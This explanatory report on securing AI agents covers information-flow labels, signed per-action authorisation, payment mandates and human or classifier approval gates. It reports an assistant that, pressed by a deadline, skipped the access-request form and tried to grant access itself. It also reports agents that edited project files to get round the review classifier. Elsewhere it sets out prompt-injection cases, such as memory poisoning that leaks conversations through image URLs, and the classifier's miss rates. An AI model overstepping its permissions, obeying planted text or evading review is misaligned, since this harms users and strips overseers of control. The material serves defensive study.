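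Let vᵢ be the number of times the agent needs a person during task i. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the sum of vᵢ over the tasks the agent completes. The task completion rate TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with vᵢ no greater than k. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, needing a person zero, one and three times, and fails the fourth after needing a person five times. Its HITL load is 4, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50% and its TCR@3 is 75%.

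The five requests in the failed task don't count toward the HITL load, because the researchers assume a person would notice the lack of progress and stop the agent. An agent can therefore lower its load by completing fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a much lower load than the ordinary agent (7.8 versus 59.4), but it also completed fewer tasks (56.3% versus 72.2%).

The table gives the AgentDojo results for OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5. The ordinary agent asks before every consequential call, and the agent with labels asks only when a call fails the policy check.

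| Model | Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited help | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Ordinary | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| o3-mini | Ordinary with labels | 62.5% | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
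| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With o3-mini, labels alone cut the requests by about a third without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was much larger with GPT-5, where Prudentia needed a person about once for every eleven tasks it completed. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse, completing 42.5% of tasks without help to FIDES's 50.3%. Planning around a policy probably takes a capable model. GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, so the results do not show how much Prudentia would help late-2026 models.

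Prudentia also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, a banking task cost about 3.9 US cents using Prudentia, compared with 1.5 cents using FIDES and 0.4 cents using the ordinary agent with labels.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, no attack on Prudentia succeeded, and it needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. But the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without opening anyone else's text, so WASP tests the design where it should work best.

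The absence of successful attacks on AgentDojo depends partly on the researchers' assumption that a human reviewer would reject every harmful call. No people took part in the experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that people who see too many requests start approving them carelessly. The researchers also trusted the tools, so they did not test attacks hidden in tool descriptions. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) left AgentDojo out of their study, *APPA*, partly because leading models now resist its attacks without any added defence.

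### Keeping labels on stored memory

All of these protections can fail if an agent stores data without keeping track of where it came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app. An attacker planted an instruction in a document or website, and the app saved it to memory and treated it as the user's own preference. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the web address of an invisible image.

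A slower version of the same attack could also work on the invoice agent. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details, which include a thief's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The request is genuine and the account number comes from the agent's own memory, so the number may look trustworthy.

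SPA prevents this by storing each value with its original label. On Tuesday the planner sees only a description of the stored data, such as "details of Monday's invoice", and writes a complete plan. When the plan retrieves the account number, the untrusted label comes with it, and the software rejects the payment before any tool runs. The planner can't try again, because an attacker might exploit repeated attempts to find a plan that passes.

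Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo with tasks that run over several requests. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on this version and never on the original. But label checks reduced the share of tasks SPA completed from 62.5% to 35.3% on the extended version, and from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original. Most of the loss came from plans that passed outside data to a consequential tool, as paying an invoice usually does.

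PerMIT, the system from Jiang and colleagues, adds a way to use such data. When an untrusted value from memory is about to reach a sensitive tool, PerMIT displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another language model then confirms or rejects the value. Jiang and colleagues proved that a sensitive tool receives only values that the user typed or that a person or model confirmed for that tool, and they checked the central proofs by computer. The proof assumes that the labels and the display are accurate, and it doesn't cover whether the decision to confirm was right.

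A confirmation in PerMIT applies to one value and one tool, and the agent can reuse it later. It isn't tied to the other values in the same call. Suppose a clerk confirms account 881 for a €200 bill, and a week later confirms €12,400 as the amount due to a different supplier. PerMIT's guarantee would not stop the agent from paying €12,400 to account 881, because the clerk has confirmed both values for the payment tool.

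### Recovering from a blocked action

Once an agent has read something untrusted, nothing it reads later can make its prompt trusted again, because combined data takes the label of its least trusted part. In a long task, one careless read can therefore block every later payment. Telling the model to try again wastes time, and developers may be tempted to switch off the checks.

APPA, the system from Kravchenko and colleagues, responds to a blocked call by listing permitted ways forward. The agent may have to complete an earlier step that the policy requires, pass the data through an approved cleaning program, or get a ruling from a person or other authority. The ruling covers only that exact call and doesn't improve any labels, so the agent cannot reuse it for another payment.

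APPA can also prevent the agent from getting stuck by having a temporary copy read the untrusted page. The copy starts with the main agent's prompt and label, reads the page, and returns an answer in a form that the main agent fixed beforehand. The form can include numbers within set limits and choices from a list, but no free text. The software then discards the copy's prompt. An attacker can still make the copy return a false answer that fits the form, so the company has to decide in advance whether to trust the copy's answers.

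Across two benchmarks and three models, Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 runs, while APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of a set of simulated office tasks. Completion fell to 35% when its recovery process lacked the list of ways forward and to 56.5% when it lacked temporary copies, but no attacks succeeded in either case.

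The 1,320 runs reused only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than runs of 1,320 different tasks would be. APPA did much better than two versions of FIDES, but the researchers configured those versions themselves, using policies that lacked several of the rules the office tasks tested. We can therefore infer little about how APPA would compare with a carefully configured FIDES.

### False data with a trusted label

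An integrity label, like a signature, shows where data came from, not whether it is true. Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction for PerMIT, where trust refers to a value's source and authorisation rather than its factual correctness. If the company labels its packaging supplier's signed invoices as trusted, and the supplier bills for 120 boxes after delivering 100, the invoice keeps its trusted label through to payment.

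Labels can also be wrong from the start. If a thief phones the finance department and persuades a clerk to type the thief's account number into a supplier's record, the software will label the number as trusted because an employee entered it.

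## Signed authorisation for individual actions

An integrity label can stop the invoice agent from paying into an account whose number came from a stranger's email. When the number is correct, someone at the company needs a way to approve the payment. Signed authorisation permits that one payment without giving the agent a general power to make others. The case for such narrow permissions goes back to an accident on a shared computer in the 1970s.

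### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes how a compiler destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used the compiler to translate their code into a form a computer could run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file, and because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

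The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy blames this rather than the code that wrote the output, which was correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. A rule against writing to SYSX would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to do so, and a rule protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

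Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and permit the holder to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for his own output file instead of typing a name. He would have no capability for the billing file, so he could not pass one to the compiler.

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with the company's authority but gets account numbers from outsiders, and nothing in a payment request shows whether it reflects the company's wishes or an outsider's. A signed authorisation works much like a capability, because it both identifies the action and permits it.

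### An agent with its user's credentials

The quickest way to set up an agent is to have it log in as the person it works for. If the finance manager gives the invoice agent her password, it can pay invoices, but it may also be able to add suppliers, approve contracts and read the payroll. An attacker could make it use any of these powers by planting a sentence in an email.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. In another example, a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up, so an attacker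 can exploit an old permission that the system should have rechecked for each request.

An agent can exceed its authority even when no one is attacking it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant access itself.

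Shared credentials also make the logs less useful. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that a log may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or an agent did it. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that he would not give an agent his own privileges or roles, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

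### One signed change of bank details

Suppose an email from the packaging supplier announces a new bank account. The agent has its own identity and key, and it can propose changes to the supplier database but not make them. A safe change could work as follows.

1. The agent proposes the new account. Ordinary software turns the proposal into a record with a fixed set of fields: the agent, the finance manager it works for, the action, the supplier's number, the old account, the new account, an expiry time and a unique serial number.
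2. Software that the agent cannot control displays this record on the manager's phone.
3. The manager calls the supplier on a number from an old contract. If the supplier confirms the change, she signs the record with a private key in the phone's security chip. The chip requires her fingerprint, so the agent cannot sign for her.
4. The agent sends the signed record to the database service with its request, and authenticates itself with its own key.
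5. The service verifies the manager's signature and checks that she is still entitled to change bank details. It also checks that the caller is the agent in the record, that the record has not expired, and that the request matches it in every field.
6. The service checks that the supplier's current account is the old account in the record, and that nobody has used the serial number before. It then marks the number as used and changes the account in one indivisible operation.

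The supplier's number prevents the agent from applying the permission to a different supplier. The old account number prevents a delayed request from overwriting a correction made after the manager signed. The last step has to be indivisible because otherwise two copies of the request could arrive together and both be accepted before the serial number is marked as used. A duplicate would do little harm here, but a duplicate payment would cost the company another €12,400.

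Single use causes a problem if the service makes the change but its reply gets lost. The agent can't determine whether the request worked, so it can't safely request a new authorisation and try again. In Vuppala's solution, the service responds to an identical retry from the same agent by returning the original result without repeating the action.

### What the signer sees

The manager's signature covers the record itself, but she decides whether to sign by reading a description on a screen. If the agent writes that description, it could display "routine update to packaging supplier" while the record contains a thief's account number. The database service would accept her signature because it would be valid. Software that no language model controls must therefore generate the display from the exact record she is about to sign. The display should show the whole account number and take the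 supplier's name from the company's own database, because the sender of an email can use any name.

Thieves exploited this gap in February 2025, when they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Moving the money required several people to sign on separate hardware devices. The thieves had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, so that it showed a routine transfer while the devices received a transaction that gave the thieves control of the funds. The signers could not easily check the transaction in the form the devices presented, and they signed it.

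A correct display only gives the signer a chance to notice a problem. Whether busy people use that chance is a separate question.

### Comparing the signed record with the request

Verifying the signature provides very little protection if the service then carries out whatever the agent requests, because the agent could attach the manager's signature on a €200 payment to a request for €12,400. The service can compare every field of the request with the signed record, as the database service does in step 5, or it can ignore the agent's values and carry out the action in the signed record. Vuppala's design takes the second approach, with a separate service that grants access using only the details in the approval record.

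Comparisons can fail because of formatting. A German invoice may write twelve thousand four hundred euros as "12.400", which English software could read as twelve euros and forty cents. If the signing software and the payment system interpret the number differently, the company pays a different amount from the one the manager approved. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) avoids this by converting each proposed action to one standard form, called an action manifest, before any check. Every permission then applies only to that manifest.

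Signing only an object's name may also be insufficient. If a manager authorises an agent to run a file called `cleanup.sh`, someone could change the file's contents after the manager signs but before the agent runs it. Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, therefore requires authorisation for the exact effect of content such as program code and database commands. It also requires a single-use permission to run that content, because a planted message could otherwise make the agent repeat an approved action.

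In a test, agents using CXI safely completed only 231 of 400 coding tasks, though Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action getting through. CXI relies on correct policies and on trusted software that decides which effects are acceptable, so the result shows that the gate enforced its rules, but a company could still write the wrong ones.

### OAuth tokens and passkeys

Many online services use a standard called OAuth to let other programs act on a user's account. After the user agrees, a server gives the program a token to present instead of the user's password. These tokens often grant broad permissions, such as access to a whole mailbox.

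Two extensions make OAuth more suitable for agents. Token exchange lets an agent trade the user's token for one that identifies both the user and the agent, so the service can tell the agent's requests from the user's own. Rich authorisation requests let a program ask for permission to do something specific, such as pay €12,400 to one account, instead of permission to make payments. Vuppala notes that neither extension defines what a user may delegate, which the organisation has to decide and the receiving service has to enforce. The service also has to ensure that each payment token can be used only once.

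An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who has a copy. An extension called DPoP ties the token to a private key, and the agent must provide a signature made with that key each time it uses the token. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without also stealing the key.

Passkeys can provide the person's signature. A passkey is a private key, stored on a phone or computer, that people use to sign in to websites. The website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it once the user has given a fingerprint or PIN. This shows that someone was present, but the signed data doesn't normally include a payee or an amount. To authorise a payment, the service can derive the challenge from a hash of the payment record, so the signature is valid only for that record. The user still depends on the web page to show the record correctly. Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard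 for card and bank payments, addresses this by having the browser display the payee and amount and include them in the signed data.

European Union rules already apply a similar principle to online payments. The authentication code must be specific to the payment's amount and payee, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to turn such standards into practical guidance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

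A NIST blog post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), followed in August. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post, it warns against giving agents their users' credentials and against long-lived access keys. An agent that runs for a few minutes should get credentials that expire about as quickly and permit only what its task needs. NIST also mentions work on "flight plans", in which a person approves the limits of an agent's task in advance and the system stops the agent if it exceeds them.

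In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the log of its actions. The component that decides what the agent attempts should be separate from the one that decides what it may do. This separation would have stopped Vuppala's assistant, because an argument about a deadline could not have changed its permissions.

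NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. By mid-November its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI). NIST plans demonstrations and a detailed implementation guide, so companies deploying agents in late 2026 have its principles but not yet a design they can copy.

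### Payment mandates

Payment companies have gone further towards a signature for each action. The most detailed public specification is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which covers purchases by shopping agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code, with no language model, to do all the verification. The user's permission is a signed record called a mandate. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

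1. The merchant signs the final basket and its price, and sends them to the agent.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a hash of the signed basket.
3. A "Trusted Surface", a screen run by ordinary software, displays the purchase, and the user signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details verifies the payment mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
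5. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, checks that its hash matches the basket, and takes the payment.

If planted text leads the agent to swap the basket after the user has signed, the hash no longer matches and the merchant refuses the order. This protection is lost if merchants accept orders without mandates. *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use AP2 with UCP, a wider standard for online shopping, therefore forbids this once both sides have agreed to use AP2.

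Version 0.2 also lets an agent buy things while the user is away. The user signs an open mandate in advance, with limits such as a budget and the cards the agent may use. The open mandate contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase with its own key, and the payment companies and the merchant check that the purchase is within the user's limits. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

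An agent could try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but an agent that has followed planted text may break this rule. A payment company that keeps its own list of used mandates doesn't have to rely on the agent's compliance.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. An alliance working group chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa is using it as one basis for new specifications. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof record of the actions a user has authorised, which it developed with Google to be compatible with AP2. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, focuses on identity.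 Agents sign their web requests so that merchants can recognise them.

Adoption seems to be at an early stage. Lumar, which sells website analysis software, put it at "early pilots" in July 2026 on its page *AP2*, though this is one vendor's impression rather than a count of transactions. The invoice agent would also need to make bank transfers. The AP2 overview says the initial version supports payments such as credit and debit cards, and lists real-time bank transfers among its future plans.

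### Requiring several signatures

A company can reduce its dependence on one signer by requiring signatures from any m of n people. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining each person's key, and each person is unavailable 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least m keys is

P = Σₖ₌ₘⁿ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where p is 0.01 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. A similar sum gives the chance that too few people are available to sign.

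| Signatures required | Thief gets enough keys | Too few signers available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Requiring both of two signers to approve an action makes theft much harder but nearly doubles the delays. Requiring any two of three makes theft harder than with a single signer and also reduces delays. These comparisons assume that the signers fail independently, but in the Bybit theft one altered web page deceived all of them at once. For a change of bank details, the second signer should call the supplier rather than rely on the first signer's notes.

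The company can collect separate signatures or split one private key among several people. For a two-of-three split, a computer picks a secret straight line whose height at zero is the key, and gives each person a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. In the modular arithmetic that real systems use, one point reveals nothing about the key. Rebuilding the key puts it on a single computer, where a thief could copy it, so newer methods let each person compute part of the signature without rebuilding the key. Separate signatures are simpler, and they show who signed.

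The US military applies the same idea to nuclear weapons. Its two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know enough to recognise a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other. In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

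The two-person rule does not help if both people conspire or if someone seizes the weapon. Permissive action links, which are coded locks inside the weapons, address both cases because the people who have the weapon can't arm it until higher command sends them the code. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Because the lock is inside the weapon, it works even if everyone nearby ignores procedure. For the same reason, the supplier database should enforce a signature requirement itself instead of relying on the agent to ask for a signature. But a permissive action link grants broader permission than a signed payment, because the code unlocks the weapon without specifying a target.

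A lock's security also depends on how people manage its code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlocking code at eight zeros into the 1970s so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code.

### Broad mandates, stolen keys and false information

Signing in advance saves time, but it gives the agent back some of the general power that signing each action removes. Suppose the finance manager signs a mandate for the invoice agent to pay any supplier up to €15,000 at a time and €100,000 in total before the end of the month. A thief who gets his account into a supplier's record could take the whole €100,000 in seven payments, all within the mandate. The manager could limit the mandate to open purchase orders and to accounts unchanged for 60 days. The thief would have to wait two months, but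 each new condition also stops some genuine payments. A shopper faces the same problem with less at stake. If he signs a mandate for running shoes at up to €120, planted text on a shop's website could lead his agent to pay €120 for a pair worth €60.

The damage a stolen key can do depends on what the key permits. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* reports that in August 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky, who works for a security vendor, blames the tokens' broad and rarely reviewed access. A thief who stole the invoice agent's key could submit only changes that the manager had already signed. The manager's key would be far more valuable to the thief, who could use it to sign his own changes. Keeping that key on a security chip makes it hard to copy, and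 requiring a second signature means the key alone cannot authorise a change.

A thief who can deceive the signer doesn't need to steal the signing key. Suppose he emails new bank details from the packaging supplier's real mailbox, and the manager checks them by calling the number in his email instead of the one in an old contract. He answers and confirms the new account, she signs the change, and every check passes. The signature will later help establish who approved the change, but it won't recover the money.

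The company could make this harder by registering a public key for each supplier and requiring both the supplier's and the manager's signatures on any new account. A thief with access only to the mailbox could not produce the supplier's signature. But he could write to say that the supplier had lost its key and needed to register a new one, and someone in finance would have to decide whether to believe him.

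## Human approval as a gate

A signature can prove that the finance manager approved a new bank account, but not that she checked it first. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes asking a person before each consequential action as the most common safeguard for agents that use tools. It is also one of the easiest to add, because it takes little more than a dialog box. How much it protects the company depends on who reads the box and what it contains.

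### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer protects the company only if she refuses harmful requests at a higher rate than harmless ones. If she reads none of the requests and approves 97% of them, she will stop about 3% of frauds and 3% of honest payments, which is no better than refusing requests at random.

To tell the two apart, she needs information the attacker did not supply, such as the supplier's phone number from an old contract. She also needs to understand what she is reviewing. A clerk who has paid the packaging supplier for years may notice that an invoice lists boxes the company has never used, but a temporary replacement probably won't.

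The person approving payments must also be free to refuse them. If her manager complains about every late payment and never hears about the frauds she stopped, she will soon learn to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

Finally, she needs enough time to check each request. If the invoice agent sends her 120 requests a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all takes ten hours, so in practice she will check less carefully.

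### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer for permission before doing either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

Neither figure proves that people approve commands carelessly. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. A user may reject a plan because she wants a different feature rather than because she has spotted a danger. Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons for rejection.

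Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

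Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands actually ran. The testers blocked 143 of them, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

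Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands. They caught only six, probably because some of the commands the classifier missed also looked harmless to the testers.

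Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop could be a loss of attention, which security researchers call approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

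There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to support its decision to make automatic review the default. The testers were not risking their own code, and developers might take more care with a command that could delete their work. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its classifier blocked in this experiment.

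Data from real sessions gives weaker support to the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. A language model graded the harm. The groups may also have differed in other ways, since users could choose which mode to use.

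Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Automatic review had become the starting mode on every plan by a later version, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

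### How often the classifier misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how automatic review works.

1. Actions that only read data, such as searching files, run without review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the developer can inspect and undo them later.
3. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is itself a language model. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
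4. If the quick answer is to block, the model reasons through the case and makes a final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, send the decision to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the contents of files and web pages so that text planted there does not reach the classifier. Without this material, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

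In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a set of code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

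Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of misunderstanding in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, writing 128 requests whose aim was clear but whose scope was not. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job", and the job list includes similar jobs that belong to other people. The researchers fixed the permitted targets in advance. Of the 253 changes the agent attempted, 142 went beyond the user's permission. Automatic review let 115 of those 142 (81%) through.

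File edits account for part of this result. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored data, it often edited a file in the project folder that listed the data. Such edits skip the classifier, so all 51 harmful ones went through. The classifier received the other 91 harmful actions and missed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it received.

The table lists the published miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran one of the tests for Anthropic and attacked the classifier with synthetic examples.

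| Test | Harmful actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | Not reported | 7% |
| Dangerous commands in the tester experiment, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions beyond the user's wishes, March | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier received, April | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions, April | 142 | 81.0% |

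The rates differ mainly because the tests contain different kinds of harm. Sending a password file to a stranger is dangerous in almost any session, so the classifier can recognize the danger from the command alone. Cancelling job 4819 is harmful only if the job belongs to someone else, and the classifier may have no record of the owner. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, and they warn against comparing their rate directly with Anthropic's 17%. Their test used synthetic tasks and ran each request once. Anthropic also changed the classifier after March, for example by giving it more information about where a command would send data.

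A similar classifier for the invoice agent would probably stop it from emailing the payroll to a stranger, but would be much less reliable at catching the agent confusing two suppliers with similar names.

Anthropic's prompt injection results provide limited evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models with automatic review switched on, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded.

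### Security warnings, drug alerts and automated advice

People ignored computer warnings long before they supervised agents. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. When the browser could not verify a website's identity, Google Chrome users continued anyway 70.2% of the time, compared with 33.0% for Mozilla Firefox users, probably partly because Firefox saved users' earlier exceptions and so showed fewer repeat warnings. But users of both browsers ignored fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings.

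Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous doses, allergies and drug interactions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined more than 157,000 alerts in outpatient care. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and the researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean that the doctors are careless, that the alerts are poor, or both. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit.

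Rare dangers are also easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A person reviewing an agent's requests is closer to the second situation, since nearly all the requests are harmless.

A reviewer may also accept a computer's suggestion over better evidence in front of her. Psychologists call this automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with accurate instruments. Some students also had an automated aid that usually pointed out important events but sometimes missed them. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events it missed, while students with the aid responded correctly to 59%, although their instruments showed the same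 information.

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%. An invoice agent that presents a payment as "verified, ready to approve" may influence a finance clerk in the same way.

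### Stuxnet and the control room

Even an alert, expert reviewer cannot catch an attack if the attacker controls everything she sees. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) explains how one version closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them to the control room in a loop during the attack, so the operators' screens looked normal and the automatic alarms were not triggered.

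The operators had the authority to shut the equipment down, but they saw nothing on their screens to suggest they should. If an attacker makes a dangerous state look exactly like a normal one, a reviewer will refuse to continue equally often in both. Her catch rate, the share of harmful actions she stops, then equals her false alarm rate. For example, if she mistakenly stops 3% of normal operations, she will also stop only 3% of attacks.

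A second operator at the same screen would not have helped. Someone reading a mechanical pressure gauge beside the centrifuges could have noticed the attack, because the gauge's reading did not pass through the computers that Stuxnet controlled. The finance clerk has the same problem as the operators if a thief has already changed the supplier record she checks.

### Asking rarely

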